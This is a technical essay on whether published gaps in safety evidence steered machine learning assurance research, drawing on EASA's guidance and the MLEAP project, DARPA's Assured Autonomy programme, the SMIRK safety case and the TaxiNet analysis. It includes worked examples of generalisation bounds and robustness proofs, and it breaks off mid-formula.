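# Did assurance gaps steer machine learning research in autonomous vehicles and aviation?

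## What an evidence gap is and how to tell that it steered research

Safety assurance is the part of engineering concerned with showing that a system is safe enough to use, as distinct from making it safe. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power have practised it for decades, and their methods for software assume that people first wrote down what the program should do and then built it to match. Learned components don't fit that assumption. They are parts of a system, usually neural networks, whose behaviour comes from training on data and not from written rules. Since about 2016, as makers of cars and aircraft have tried to use them for jobs like spotting pedestrians or finding a runway, regulators, standards writers and research funders have listed the safety evidence that nobody could yet supply. It is plausible, but hard to establish, that researchers read these lists and set to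 work on the missing evidence.

Seven cases bear on the question. Five start from an assurance method or the people behind one: the machine learning guidance that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has developed since 2020; Assured Autonomy, a programme set out in 2017 by DARPA, the US Department of Defense's research agency; AMLAS, the University of York's 2021 method for arguing the safety of learned components; safety cases for pedestrian detection from Sweden and Germany, published in 2021 and 2022; and UL 4600, a 2020 safety standard for self-driving vehicles. The other two serve as comparisons because people first named those gaps outside the assurance methods. They are ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, and the question of how many test miles a self-driving car must cover before the miles prove anything.

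### A safety case in miniature

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. When the argument also covers other properties, such as security, engineers call it an assurance case. The usual definition of a safety case comes from the UK Ministry of Defence's Defence Standard 00-56, and *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) uses nearly the same wording.

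In a safety case, the developer has to argue that the outcome is safe, and listing the good practices it followed is not enough. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) traces safety cases to sectors such as energy, petrochemicals and transport, where assurance once meant following design rules for the product. After accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that such rules did not push a firm to examine the safety of its own system as a whole. Under a safety case, the system counts as unsafe until the developer has argued convincingly that it is safe. The paper also concedes that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though most practitioners think they do, and that critics say they give false comfort.

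*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a safety case for SMIRK, an emergency braking system that runs in a simulator and uses a camera and a neural network to recognise pedestrians on country roads. One of SMIRK's requirements is a convenient claim for showing the parts of an evidence gap.

- Claim: within 50 metres of the car, the component misses no more than 7% of pedestrians on or close to the road.
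- Evidence: a test on images that the network never saw in training. Suppose (these figures are made up) that the test images show 2,000 pedestrians and the network misses 120 of them, or 6%.
- Argument: the reasons why 6% on those 2,000 justifies the claim about the road.

Most of the difficulty sits in the argument. The developer has to show that the 2,000 pedestrians resemble those the car will meet in its operational design domain, meaning the stated conditions in which the system should work, such as weather and road type. No near-copies of the test images may have slipped into the training set. And a miss rate of 7% has to be low enough for the car to brake in time, which is less obvious than it looks. The camera delivers ten frames a second, so somebody whom the network misses in one frame may turn up in the next. Borg and colleagues therefore add a requirement on runs of frames: in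 99% of sequences of five, the component may miss no pedestrian more than once. If misses fell independently, with probability 0.07 in each frame, the chance of at most one miss in five would be

$$0.93^5 + 5 \times 0.07 \times 0.93^4 \approx 0.958,$$

which falls short of 99%. Misses probably don't fall independently anyway, since the dark coat that hid somebody in one frame is still there a tenth of a second later. So a test result can meet the 7% claim and leave the claim about sequences wide open, and the sequences are closer to what decides whether the car stops.

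### Where conventional software assurance breaks down

A braking program with no learning in it might be built around one rule, which is to brake if the stopping distance exceeds the distance to the obstacle. *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* (2023) describes the principle of DO-178C, the main aviation standard for software: developers trace every line of code to a requirement and every requirement to code. Here the requirement is the braking rule, and developers can trace it to the line that implements it and back. Testers then write tests from the requirements and measure structural coverage, the share of the code's statements and branches that the tests have exercised. A line that no test reaches may be doing something nobody wanted. A colleague can also check the program by reading it.

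Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022), in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, worked through the standard for a neural network that stops learning before it enters service. Tracing and review both fail because the network's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and nobody can say which requirement a given weight implements. Coverage also fails, even though engineers can measure it and the score is excellent. The code that runs a network is mostly multiplication and addition with very few branches, and in a result that Dmitriev and colleagues cite, one randomly picked test input covered 100% of it. An input on which the network mistakes a child for a bollard could run exactly the same lines, so full coverage doesn't show that the network behaves correctly.

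The developer also cannot classify the weights as configuration data, DO-178C's category for things like lookup tables, because the standard would then require the developer to verify all the behaviour that results from them. That is practical for a small table but, in their judgement, impossible for a large network.

They do find a way to meet the standard at Level D, the second lowest of its five levels of criticality, because the objectives for low-level requirements do not apply there. This limits the complaint, since the old standard can accommodate a learned component whose failure matters little. The result does not extend to a component that must keep a car from hitting a pedestrian.

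Cars come under different standards but face a related difficulty. ISO 26262, the established standard, covers hazards caused by malfunctions. It does not cover a camera system that misses a pedestrian against a low sun, because that system is doing what its training made it do. ISO 21448 covers such hazards, but Borg and colleagues point out that it leaves each organisation to work out how to collect evidence and argue that it is sufficient. According to *Assured Autonomy* (Neema, 2017), the briefing that introduced DARPA's programme, engineers can provide safety assurance for a brake-by-wire system that a driver operates, but not once a trained vision network and a controller that learns decide when to brake.

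### The claims that remain

Without tracing, coverage and review, the pedestrian argument rests on claims about data and behaviour. Four of them matter most.

The developer has to claim that the data are representative, meaning that the images cover the light, weather, clothing and postures the car will encounter, including the rare ones. Counting images cannot settle this, because somebody first had to choose which features to count, and the count will look complete even if nobody thought to include people pushing bicycles.

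Generalisation is how well a component keeps its performance on data outside its training set. From 120 misses in 2,000, a statistician can compute a 95% interval of roughly 5% to 7%, so even the invented test only just supports the claim. That interval applies only to pedestrians sampled in the same way as the test set, so it doesn't cover pedestrians on a wet road in November.

Robustness is how well a component keeps its performance under disturbed or unusual inputs, such as dirt on the lens, glare, fog, or a pattern designed to fool the network. Tests can only sample these inputs. Formal verification mathematically proves that a property holds for every input in a stated set, but engineers must first define that set, and it is very hard to write a formula for every way rain can alter an image. Borg and colleagues relied on testing for SMIRK because they judged it substantially more mature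 than verification for networks of that kind.

The last claim, that the specification is complete, is perhaps the most awkward, because developers turn to machine learning for tasks whose rules they cannot write down. Nobody has a definition of "pedestrian" in terms of pixels, for example. Hawkins and colleagues show how a requirement on the car can be translated into one on the network. At the level of the car, the component must identify pedestrians on or close to a crossing, in their correct position, from 50 metres away. For the network, this becomes a requirement that every bounding box (the rectangle it draws around a person) be at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that would contain the whole pedestrian. A network that draws no boxes at all would meet this second requirement. A companion requirement on misses closes that loophole, but it is unclear how an assessor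 would know that there are no others. *Assured Autonomy* (Topcu, Bliss and colleagues, 2020), a workshop report that shares its title with DARPA's programme, calls the lack of clear requirements a significant bottleneck for verification.

An evidence gap is a claim that a safety argument needs but that no available method can yet support well enough. Some gaps are obvious from the start, while others become clear only when someone writes the argument out rigorously. In *Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures*, for example, Cheng, Schuster and Burton (2021) turned an assurance case for pedestrian detection into formal proof obligations and found that the case lacked claims it needed.

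People who write about evidence gaps generally hope that somebody will fill them. Topcu and colleagues expected that if researchers agreed on requirements and ways to evaluate them, new techniques would follow and regulators would have a reason to adopt the results.

Researchers now have the same hope for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems, and draft safety case sketches that mark the missing evidence. In 2024 AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, wrote that mapping evidence and open research "will inform prioritisation and planning for models yet to arrive". *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) accordingly includes a set of open problems. In September 2026 OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, with full safety cases as an "aspirational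 north star". Lists of gaps for vehicles and aircraft have existed for up to a decade, which is long enough to see what effects they have.

### Four tests of influence

To say that a gap steered research is to make a causal claim. Four tests bear on it:

1. Somebody wrote the gap down before the research began.
2. The researchers cite that document, or a funder paid for the work because of it.
3. The output answers the gap as written, and not some easier neighbour of it.
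4. The output went back into the assurance method, for instance as a technique in the next edition of the guidance.

Publication dates are the easiest evidence to check, but they prove little. Researchers have proposed neuron coverage, a measure of how many of a network's neurons a set of tests activates, as a substitute for structural coverage. This work began before the 2022 analysis by Dmitriev and colleagues, though a reader comparing the two might take it for a response to the complaint about structural coverage. DeepXplore, a tool that looks for inputs on which similar driving networks disagree while trying to raise neuron coverage, appeared in 2017. DeepTest, which alters road images and checks whether the steering stays consistent, appeared in 2018. Both also predate AMLAS.

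Even when the order is right, the research might have happened anyway. A gap list and a research project can share a cause: Neema's slides cite a newspaper report from July 2016 on a fatal Tesla crash, and any computer scientist could have read the same report. Neural networks were also spreading fast through image recognition, so people with no interest in certification had reasons of their own to study how they fail. This is where the comparison cases earn their place. If research moved just as quickly on gaps that came from elsewhere, an assurance body's naming of a gap probably added little. (Two comparisons make a weak control group, and nobody assigned the gaps at random.)

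A citation is better evidence than a date, but it can still mislead, because every paper has to open by saying why the work matters, and a regulator's list of open problems can supply a reason after the fact. Funding is more convincing, although a research group can describe work it had already planned in the language of a new call. The evidence for SMIRK is mixed. AMLAS clearly shaped its safety case, which follows the six AMLAS stages and contains the 34 pieces of documentation that AMLAS prescribes. But AMLAS cannot explain why the Swedish projects behind SMIRK existed, because they began in 2016, five years before York published AMLAS, and the team adopted it during the last project.

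Checking whether a research output fills the gap takes some technical judgement. For example, a proof that no small change to an image's pixels alters a network's answer is a robustness result, but it gives an assessor little evidence about how the network performs in rain.

An example of a return to the method is the set of argument patterns that Picardi and colleagues published in 2020, which, according to Borg and colleagues, later became AMLAS. Such a return shows that the people who write the guidance found the work useful. It can also happen without any steering, when they adopt a technique invented for other reasons, so this test must be combined with the tests on dates and citations. If a case passes all four tests, it is hard to maintain that the gap had no part in the research, but the tests still cannot show how much later the same work would have come without the gap.

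### Four steps to usable evidence

Research can address a gap and still be years away from helping an assessor, the person who judges a safety case. Evidence is usable when an assessor can rely on it. A method reaches that point in four steps: researchers publish it, somebody tries it on a realistic system, a regulator or standards body adopts it in guidance, and an authority or company relies on it in an approval or deployment decision.

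Work on SMIRK counts as a trial on a realistic system because SMIRK is a whole braking system, with radar, camera and brakes, and runs in an industrial-quality simulator. The system is nowhere near a deployment decision, and Borg and colleagues stress that nobody should ever use it in a real vehicle. A passing mention of a technique in guidance is weaker than its acceptance as a means of compliance, which is a method the regulator has agreed to accept for showing that a developer has met a requirement. The steps can come out of order, since a company may rely on a method long before any standard mentions it.

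Dmitriev and colleagues warned in 2022 that the consensus process for writing standards could take many years, as it had for DO-178C, and described new methods for assuring learned components as "often in their infancy". A joint committee of EUROCAE and SAE, two bodies that write aviation standards, had published its own account of the gaps only the year before.

Each of the seven cases therefore has a date or a blank at every step, and the wait is counted from the day someone first wrote the gap down. A blank at the last step is ambiguous, because companies and authorities do not always publish the evidence behind a decision. This ambiguity should be smallest for EASA, which writes guidance, commissions research and certifies aircraft.

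## EASA's machine learning guidance and the research it commissioned

EASA began publishing on machine learning in February 2020 with an AI Roadmap, in which it promised guidance in stages, beginning with systems that only assist a human. In March it published *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks* (CoDANN), a report written with Daedalean, a Swiss start-up. Daedalean was building a landing aid that uses a neural network to find the runway in a camera image, and someone had to work out what evidence could get such a system certified. CoDANN uses the landing aid as its example, surveys the mathematics of generalisation and sketches a development process for learned components.

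EASA's later list of missing evidence drew on research it had already done with a company that had a product to certify, so at this stage the research shaped the list rather than the other way around.

The list appeared in a series of concept papers, in which EASA publishes objectives it expects to impose before they become law. In the April 2021 draft, EASA wrote that "the main challenge" was to guarantee that training on sampled data "can generalize with an adequate performance on unseen operational data" (quoted in Aviation Today, 2021). EASA published the final version, Issue 1, that December as *First usable guidance for Level 1 machine learning applications*. Level 1 covers AI that assists a human, Level 2 covers teams of humans and AI, and Level 3 covers advanced automation.

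In Issue 1, EASA listed the "completeness/representativeness of data sets" and "elaborating pertinent guarantees on robustness" among its main challenges. It offered means of compliance only "where practicable", and said in a note that it would complete them as certification projects raised questions and industry standards progressed. An applicant could therefore learn from Issue 1 what to show but, in several places, not how to show it. EASA later wrote on the web page of the research project that followed that Issue 1 had identified areas where finding "efficient and practicable means of compliance" needed further research. The page lists three things to be guaranteed: generalisation, the completeness and representativeness of data, and robustness. These correspond to three of the four claims on which the pedestrian argument rested. The project had no separate task for the fourth claim,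 that the specification is complete.

### From a V to a W

Aviation engineers usually draw development as a V. On the way down, they break the requirements on the aircraft into requirements on a system and then on its software. At the bottom they write the code, and on the way up they test each level against its own requirements. A learned component leaves the bottom of the V rather empty, so EASA adds a second V for the data and the training. For a runway finder, the resulting W runs roughly like this:

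1. Engineers write the requirements and define the operational design domain, say daylight approaches to paved runways with at least five kilometres of visibility.
2. They collect and label images, split them into sets for training, validation and testing, and check that the sets are complete and representative.
3. They choose a type of network and a training procedure, and train the network.
4. They verify the trained model on images that it has not seen. This is the middle peak of the W.
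5. They convert the model to run on the aircraft's computer, perhaps by rounding its weights from 32 bits to 8, which can change its answers.
6. They verify the converted model, which EASA calls the inference model, all over again.
7. Someone independent goes back over the data and the learning, and the component then rejoins the ordinary V for testing against the requirements from step 1.

EASA also treats the operational design domain, meaning the declared operating conditions, as a "proxy" for traceability, according to mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog summary of the agency's latest draft. A developer can at least show that an output occurred under conditions they prepared the network for.

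The W-shaped process specifies where a developer must provide evidence, but it doesn't provide a way to produce that evidence, which steps 2, 4 and 6 each need. A developer could follow all seven steps conscientiously and still have no evidence at step 2 that a large set of images was large enough.

### The research contract

EASA commissioned research on these same steps. Its project factsheet, *Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP)*, lists a contract period from 3 May 2022 to 2 May 2024 and a budget of 1,457,400 euros from the European Union's Horizon Europe programme. The contractor was Airbus Protect, the Airbus group's safety and risk consultancy. It worked with LNE, France's national laboratory for metrology and testing, and Numalis, a French company that makes tools for checking neural networks.

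The gap very likely steered this project. EASA published Issue 1 in December 2021, and the contract began five months later. Each of the three technical tasks corresponds to one of the three missing guarantees. Guillaume Soudain, who wrote Issue 1, led the robustness task on EASA's side, and François Triboulet, who reviewed Issue 1, led the data task.

The gap steered only a modest amount of work. About 1.5 million euros over two years pays for perhaps half a dozen engineers, and they mostly reviewed existing methods, picked out those that looked applicable and tried them, rather than inventing new ones. For the data task alone, *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), the MLEAP Consortium's final report on the project, draws on more than 80 references, including academic methods the team had to reimplement and commercial tools it could use off the shelf. Other people had produced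 all of this for their own reasons. EASA paid to find out whether any of it would serve an applicant, which academic researchers seldom have much reason to do.

The consortium tried methods in stages. It began with toy data sets, to learn the tools and check that it had implemented the methods correctly, and moved to larger public-style data sets whose quirks the team already knew. It then applied the methods that still looked pertinent to three aviation uses:

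- Speech-to-text for air traffic control, where a network transcribes a controller's spoken instructions. The target was a word error rate of 10% regardless of background noise, speaking speed or accent (the recordings included French and Chinese accents).
- Automated visual inspection, where a network looks for dents and lightning damage on aircraft in service. The target was to detect 95% of the damage.
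- ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system for drones, where a network has to reproduce large lookup tables.

These are real aviation problems with real or realistic data, so MLEAP reached the second step towards usable evidence, the trial on a realistic system. No one would let a transcriber that gets one word in ten wrong clear an aircraft for take-off unsupervised. The target makes more sense for Level 1, where a human who heard the same instruction can catch the mistake.

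### A generalisation bound worked through

A generalisation bound is an upper limit on how often a component will err on new inputs, computed from how often it erred on inputs the developer has. The easiest kind to understand uses a test set that was not used in training.

Suppose a developer tests the runway finder on 10,000 independent images and scores each answer as right or wrong. Let \(\hat{p}\) be the error rate in the test and \(p\) the true error rate, meaning the rate over the whole population from which the images came. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result from the 1960s, limits the probability that the test was flattering by more than some margin \(\varepsilon\):

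$$P(p - \hat{p} \ge \varepsilon) \le e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

The developer wants 99.9% confidence, so sets the right-hand side to 0.001 and solves for the margin:

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/0.001)}{2 \times 10{,}000}} \approx 0.0186.$$

If the network got 1% of the test images wrong, the developer can claim with 99.9% confidence that its true error rate is below about 2.9%. The formula doesn't include the network's size or how it was trained, so the margin of 1.9 percentage points is the same for a network with ten weights as for one with ten billion. The margin is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of test images, so reducing it to 0.19 points would take a million images.

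The word "independent" is easy to skip over. Suppose that the 10,000 images are video frames from 50 landings, 200 frames from each. Frames from one landing share the same runway and the same weather, and in the extreme case the network gets all 200 right or all 200 wrong. The developer then has 50 independent samples, and the same calculation gives a margin of 26 percentage points. A real test would land somewhere between the two figures, and working out where takes some care. (Near-copies in the training set do more damage still, and the consortium lists inappropriate data splits among the common mistakes.)

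The other condition is that operation matches the test. Say the runway finder errs on 1% of images without snow and on 20% of images with it, and that a tenth of the test images show snow. The measured error rate will be about 2.9%, and the bound will come out just under 4.8%. At an airport where three approaches in ten are snowy, the true rate is

$$0.7 \times 1\% + 0.3 \times 20\% = 6.7\%,$$

well above the bound. EASA had asked for guarantees about operational data, and the bound stops one step short of that.

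### Bounds from the training data

Test images cost money, and images held back for testing can't be used for training, so theorists have long tried to compute generalisation bounds from the training data alone. Such a bound might also explain why a network generalises, while a test only shows that it did so on one occasion.

The trouble is that training picked this network precisely because it did well on these images. A low error rate on them proves little, in the way that a good exam result proves little if the student was allowed to resit until passing. To correct for this, the bound has to allow for every network that training could have picked. In the crudest version, with \(N\) possible networks and \(n\) training images, the margin becomes

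$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln N + \ln(1/0.001)}{2n}}.$$

A very small network with 1,000 weights of 8 bits each can take \(2^{8000}\) forms. With a million training images, the margin is about 5.3 percentage points, which is small enough to be useful. For a network with a million weights of 32 bits each, which is still small for a vision network, \(N\) is \(2^{32{,}000{,}000}\), and the same million images give a margin of 333 percentage points. That bound still holds, but it is useless because no error rate can exceed 100%.

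Researchers have much sharper bounds than this one. Some use the size of the weights, or how far the weights can move before the answers change, so that a large network counts as simple if training left it in a simple state. CoDANN classified these approaches in a grid, which the consortium updated before evaluating bounds for itself. It found them precise for moderately sized networks and inconclusive for deep ones, much as one would expect from the arithmetic. It also warned developers against misreading them, because some of the measures based on the size of the weights correlate negatively with generalisation. Networks that look worse by such a measure tend to do better on new data, so a developer who used it to choose between two networks would do worse than by choosing at random.

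So a developer with a deep network has to rely on the test set, which a statistician could have told EASA in 2020. The work is still useful, because an assessor who receives an impressive derivation of a training-data bound for a deep vision network can now cite an EASA-funded report as grounds for scepticism. But the third test of influence is whether the output answers the gap as written, and the part of the generalisation guarantee that works for deep networks answers an easier, related question.

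### What counts as enough data

A data set is complete if it covers all the conditions in the operational design domain, and representative if it contains them in roughly the proportions the component will encounter. These aims can conflict. A developer who wants to know how well the runway finder works in snow will include snow in the data far more often than it occurs at most airports, which makes the set more complete but less representative. The developer can correct for this by weighting the results if they know how often it snows.

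The MLEAP Consortium identified more than fifteen factors that influence completeness and representativeness, and grouped them into technical requirements, development processes and other aspects of data quality. Ideally, a method would measure one factor at a time. None of the methods the consortium tested did this for any subset of the factors, mostly because they were not designed to measure completeness or representativeness. The consortium called the information they give "fuzzy" and said it needs rigorous expert analysis.

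Suppose a tool reports that 12% of the test images lie unusually far from anything in the training set. The training set might contain no wet runways. It might also contain plenty, and the test images may have come from a different camera, or the engineers may have defined the operational design domain too loosely. An assessor can't tell from the 12% alone which explanation is right. This matters because each calls for a different remedy, and some require no change to the training data.

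Results also depended on the type of data. The methods gave the consortium usable information for tables of numbers, as in ACAS Xu, and for images. They gave nothing helpful for speech, which the consortium had converted into embeddings, the lists of numbers a network uses to represent a sound. The consortium concluded that no single tool is enough for any particular problem.

The consortium nonetheless called the results encouraging and dismissed few methods outright. It recommended a general approach in which developers first use the operational design domain to decide what data to collect, then collect more where the trained model's failures, for example on wet runways at dusk, show that the data fell short. This is sensible advice, though many developers would have arrived at it on their own. Like a count of images, it doesn't address conditions that nobody thought of.

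The 1.9-point generalisation margin is rigorous, but it applies in operation only if the data are representative, and the best MLEAP could offer for assessing that was structured expert judgement. An assessor who sees "99.9% confidence" in a safety case should check whether the figure refers to the margin or to the representativeness of the data.

### Robustness around one input at a time

EASA uses the term "robustness" broadly to cover the handling of unusual but legitimate inputs, outliers, inputs unlike the training data and deliberate attacks. The consortium added that disturbances occur at different levels of meaning. Sensor noise changes pixels, a fallen branch changes an object, and an aircraft stopped on the runway changes the whole scene.

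Formal verification can prove some robustness properties, but the consortium found that the ones it could verify were mostly local. A local property concerns a single input \(x\). It states that every input close enough to \(x\) gets the same answer:

$$\|x' - x\| \le r \;\Rightarrow\; f(x') = f(x).$$

For the runway finder, \(x\) might be one photograph of a runway, and \(r\) might allow each pixel to change by two grey levels out of 255. The proof then covers every such change, which testing cannot do. But each photograph needs its own proof, so 10,000 photographs give the developer 10,000 small proven regions and no proof about images outside them. The shadow of a cloud would take an image outside its region, because it changes the photograph by far more than two grey levels. A global property, such as "in every image within the operational design domain, the network finds the runway",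 would be much closer to what a safety case needs, but nobody has a formula for that set of images.

ForMuLA, an April 2023 report on formal methods by EASA and the aerospace company Collins, addressed the same task, and MLEAP planned to use its results.

### What came back into the guidance

The research had a way to influence the guidance that had prompted it. On 11 May 2023 the consortium published a 258-page interim report, mostly a review of existing methods, and EASA stated that it had already used preliminary results to enrich the draft of Issue 2, which was then out for comment. It highlighted one main result of the report, the first version of a general framework covering most of the machine learning steps in the W-shaped process.

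EASA published Issue 2 on 6 March 2024, according to a slide by Waller in *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*. The consortium's final report is dated 28 May 2024, twelve weeks later. The finished findings from the experiments on aviation uses, which the team was only about to start in May 2023, therefore came after Issue 2. EASA's staff led the tasks and could have seen the findings early, but the note on means of compliance in Issue 2 still presents MLEAP as a source of future answers, after two years and most of the budget had gone. That note, in EASA's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, is almost the same as in Issue 1. The main change is that research projects, "in particular" MLEAP, join certification projects and industry standards on the list of things that will complete the means of compliance.

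EASA's wording also changed between the editions, though the change may not be significant. In the 2021 draft the main challenge was to provide "guarantees" of generalisation, and in Issue 1 EASA wanted "pertinent guarantees" on robustness. Issue 2 replaced the latter with "ensuring robustness" and added a line on the "particular sources of uncertainties" that come with machine learning. According to the blog, EASA concedes in the draft of Issue 3 that nobody can exhaustively verify the behaviour of a learning system, and aims for "bounded and managed uncertainty" together with evidence that a model generalises to situations it has not encountered. In a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggests that the authorities ask applicants how they verified that a model meets "generalisation and robustness properties" at an appropriate level of performance.

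It would be rash to credit MLEAP with this softer wording, even though one would expect it from an agency that had asked for guarantees and learned how few there were. Much of the change was in place before MLEAP's final report, and the lines are introductory, not the objectives themselves. Five years of talking to machine learning engineers might also have led EASA to soften the wording, even if it had commissioned no research.

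After Issue 2, EASA moved to rulemaking. The concept papers are not binding, and EASA offers them only to help applicants until it has formal rules and acceptable means of compliance. On 10 November 2025 it published a Notice of Proposed Amendment, NPA 2025-07, in response to the European Union's AI Act. The Czech CAA's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025) gives the full title, which refers to detailed specifications "and associated acceptable means of compliance and guidance material". Of these documents, the NPA is the one that could give applicants a method with official standing.

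The NPA is still a general proposal. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, it covers Level 1 and Level 2 systems, and EASA planned a second NPA for 2026 to incorporate the general framework into the rules for individual aviation domains. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an article in the training trade press, reports that EASA intends to limit how critical the first applications may be and to exclude safety-related systems that keep learning in service. Both restrictions make the missing evidence matter less, because a low-criticality component can tolerate a margin of 1.9 points and a network that has stopped learning remains the one the developer tested.

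It is harder to tell how much of MLEAP went into the NPA. EASA's terms of reference base the rulemaking on Issue 2, so the interim findings could have reached the NPA through that document. The final findings would have had to reach it another way, most likely through people who had worked on MLEAP. Triboulet, who had reviewed Issue 1 and led the data task on EASA's side, presented the agency's work on AI assurance at its AI Days, a public conference, in August 2025. In the September 2026 paper, EASA lists MLEAP beside the NPA and describes MLEAP's topics as "central to making AI assurance practicable for aviation", but doesn't name any MLEAP method that the NPA adopted.

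Proposed Issue 3 came out on 3 June 2026, and EASA (2026) took comments on it until 12 August. It extends the guidance to reinforcement learning (in which a system learns by trial and error), symbolic AI (which reasons from explicit knowledge) and Level 3 (where there may be no human present). Each of these brings new gaps. For example, a reinforcement learning system affects which data it gets, so the idea of a fixed and representative data set no longer fits well. EASA has widened the scope before anyone has closed the three gaps of 2021 for deep networks that recognise images.

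The guidance is also cited outside the European Union's civil system. A notice from Britain's Military Aviation Authority lists EASA's roadmap among the material that applicants may consider when they seek approval for AI in military aircraft (MAA, 2025).

### The industry standard and the missing approval

In both Issue 1 and Issue 2, EASA looks to others for some of the means of compliance, namely the joint working group of EUROCAE and SAE, which published its own account of the gaps in 2021. The group is writing a process standard for learned components, to be numbered ARP6983 at SAE and ED-324 at EUROCAE. If regulators recognise it, the standard could play the same role for machine learning as DO-178C does for ordinary software. MLEAP could also have influenced the standard, since EASA and the consortium presented the interim results to the group on 30 June 2023.

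Work on the standard has been slow. EASA described it as work in progress in December 2021 and, in nearly the same words, in March 2024. The group was still presenting its work at the AI Days in August 2025, according to the agenda published by EASA (2025), and Waller's slides from that November show it as a working group among EASA's partners. Consensus is taking years, as Dmitriev and colleagues warned in 2022 that it could.

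There is no approval to report at the final step. EASA's September 2026 paper describes AI as moving from research into practical applications, and its examples are uses that people are exploring. It lists concept papers, a proposed rule, MLEAP and an ethics survey as deliverables, but no certified product. MLEAP's final report could not have been enough for an approval by itself. It opens with a disclaimer that it expresses the contractor's opinion and does not commit EASA, so an applicant using one of its methods would still have to persuade the agency that the method was good enough.

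EASA had a finished trial of methods on aviation problems about three years after the draft of April 2021, and a proposed rule after four years and seven months. After five and a half years, there is still no approval on record. EASA was expected to be the case where the lack of an approval would be easiest to interpret, but it is a little harder than hoped. The concept papers allow EASA to apply their contents to a single project through a Certification Review Item, a document in which the agency and an applicant settle how to handle something that the rules don't cover. These documents usually stay between the two. An applicant could already be relying on a test-set bound or a local robustness proof in one, and the public would probably learn of it only once the aircraft had its certificate.

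## DARPA's Assured Autonomy program

DARPA doesn't certify aircraft, but it did have a research budget. SRI's project page, *ALES in Assured Autonomy (DARPA)*, lists funding of 2.02 million, presumably dollars, for one research institute's share of the programme. That is probably more than EASA paid for all of MLEAP.

When DARPA (2017) announced the programme, it said that engineers could in principle compare an autonomous vehicle's accident rate with a human driver's, but that this would take millions of physical trials and perhaps decades. Slides by Sandeep Neema, who ran the programme, quote a RAND estimate of 11 billion miles. Simulation would reduce the number of physical trials, but DARPA thought it gave very little confidence about rare and severe events. Neema therefore wanted developers to state explicit safety goals and then produce evidence that the system met them, as in a safety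 case.

### The assurance case as an organising device

Neema split the work into four technical areas and expected to pay several teams in each:

- Design for assurance covered verification and simulation tools that produce evidence before a system goes into use.
- Assurance monitoring and control covered software that checks the system in operation, along with learning methods that respect safety limits.
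- Dynamic assurance covered the assurance case itself, in a form that a computer could re-evaluate as conditions changed.
- Integration and experimentation covered the vehicles, simulators and test problems on which everyone else would work.

The teams building the assurance case were also supposed to guide the teams building the tools and monitors, and to lead the work of combining the evidence. A team with a design tool had to show that the tool produced evidence the assurance case could use. On paper, this arrangement let gaps in the evidence steer the research about as directly as possible.

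### Evidence with a condition attached

A developer might show that an aircraft taxies safely as long as the camera images resemble the training images, but cannot promise an assessor that they always will. Neema's answer was "conditional evidence", which counts only while a runtime monitor confirms its assumptions. The monitor is software that watches the system in operation and triggers a safe response, such as stopping, when an assumption fails.

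The arrangement is sensible, but it moves much of the burden onto the monitor. If \(A\) is the assumption, then

$$P(\text{failure}) \le P(\text{failure} \mid A) + P(\text{not } A \text{ and no alarm}) + P(\text{alarm and unsafe response}).$$

Suppose, with invented figures, that verification limits failures to 1 in 10,000 runs when the assumption holds. The assumption breaks on one run in 50, and the monitor misses 5% of those breaks. The middle term is then \(0.02 \times 0.05 = 0.001\), ten times the verified limit. A developer would improve the aircraft's safety more by improving the monitor than by tightening the proof.

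Neema also set out what progress might look like in each phase:

| Measure | 2017 | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State dimensions that verification can handle | 10 or more, with no learned components | 20 | 40 | 100 |
| Learned components in the system | none | 1–2 | 2–4 | 4–6 |
| Monitoring overhead | not applicable | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Items of conditional evidence in the assurance case | not applicable | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
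| Physical trials needed | 10,000–100,000 | a tenth | a hundredth | a thousandth |

He labelled the figures as illustrations and told proposers to develop their own, so the table shows DARPA's hopes rather than commitments. The last row is the most ambitious. A thousandth of the 2017 figure is between 10 and 100 trials, and even if a vehicle completes 100 independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is almost 3%. Nearly all the remaining confidence would have to come from conditional evidence.

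### Looking for failures in TaxiNet

The best-documented example from the programme is TaxiNet, an experimental system that Boeing developed to taxi an aircraft along a runway. A neural network processes each image from a forward-facing camera on the right wing. It estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline (the cross-track error) and the angle between the aircraft's direction and the runway's (the heading error). A handwritten controller uses the two estimates to steer. Boeing's main requirement was that the aircraft stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline.

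Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, tested that claim with VerifAI, a toolkit for finding situations in which a system violates its specification. The procedure went roughly like this:

1. The engineers described a range of scenarios in a language called Scenic. They varied the time of day, clouds, rain and the aircraft's starting position and angle.
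2. VerifAI chose a scenario, and the X-Plane flight simulator ran TaxiNet in it for 30 seconds, rendering the camera images as the aircraft moved.
3. VerifAI scored each run by how far the aircraft was from violating the specification, or how badly it had violated it. The toolkit can use these scores to pick the next scenario.
4. The engineers looked for patterns in the failures and designed further tests to find their causes.

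Since some runs began up to 8 metres off the centreline, the team relaxed the requirement. The aircraft had to come within 1.5 metres during the first ten seconds and then stay there, or in the notation of temporal logic,

$$\Diamond_{[0,10]}\,\Box\,(\text{CTE} \le 1.5),$$

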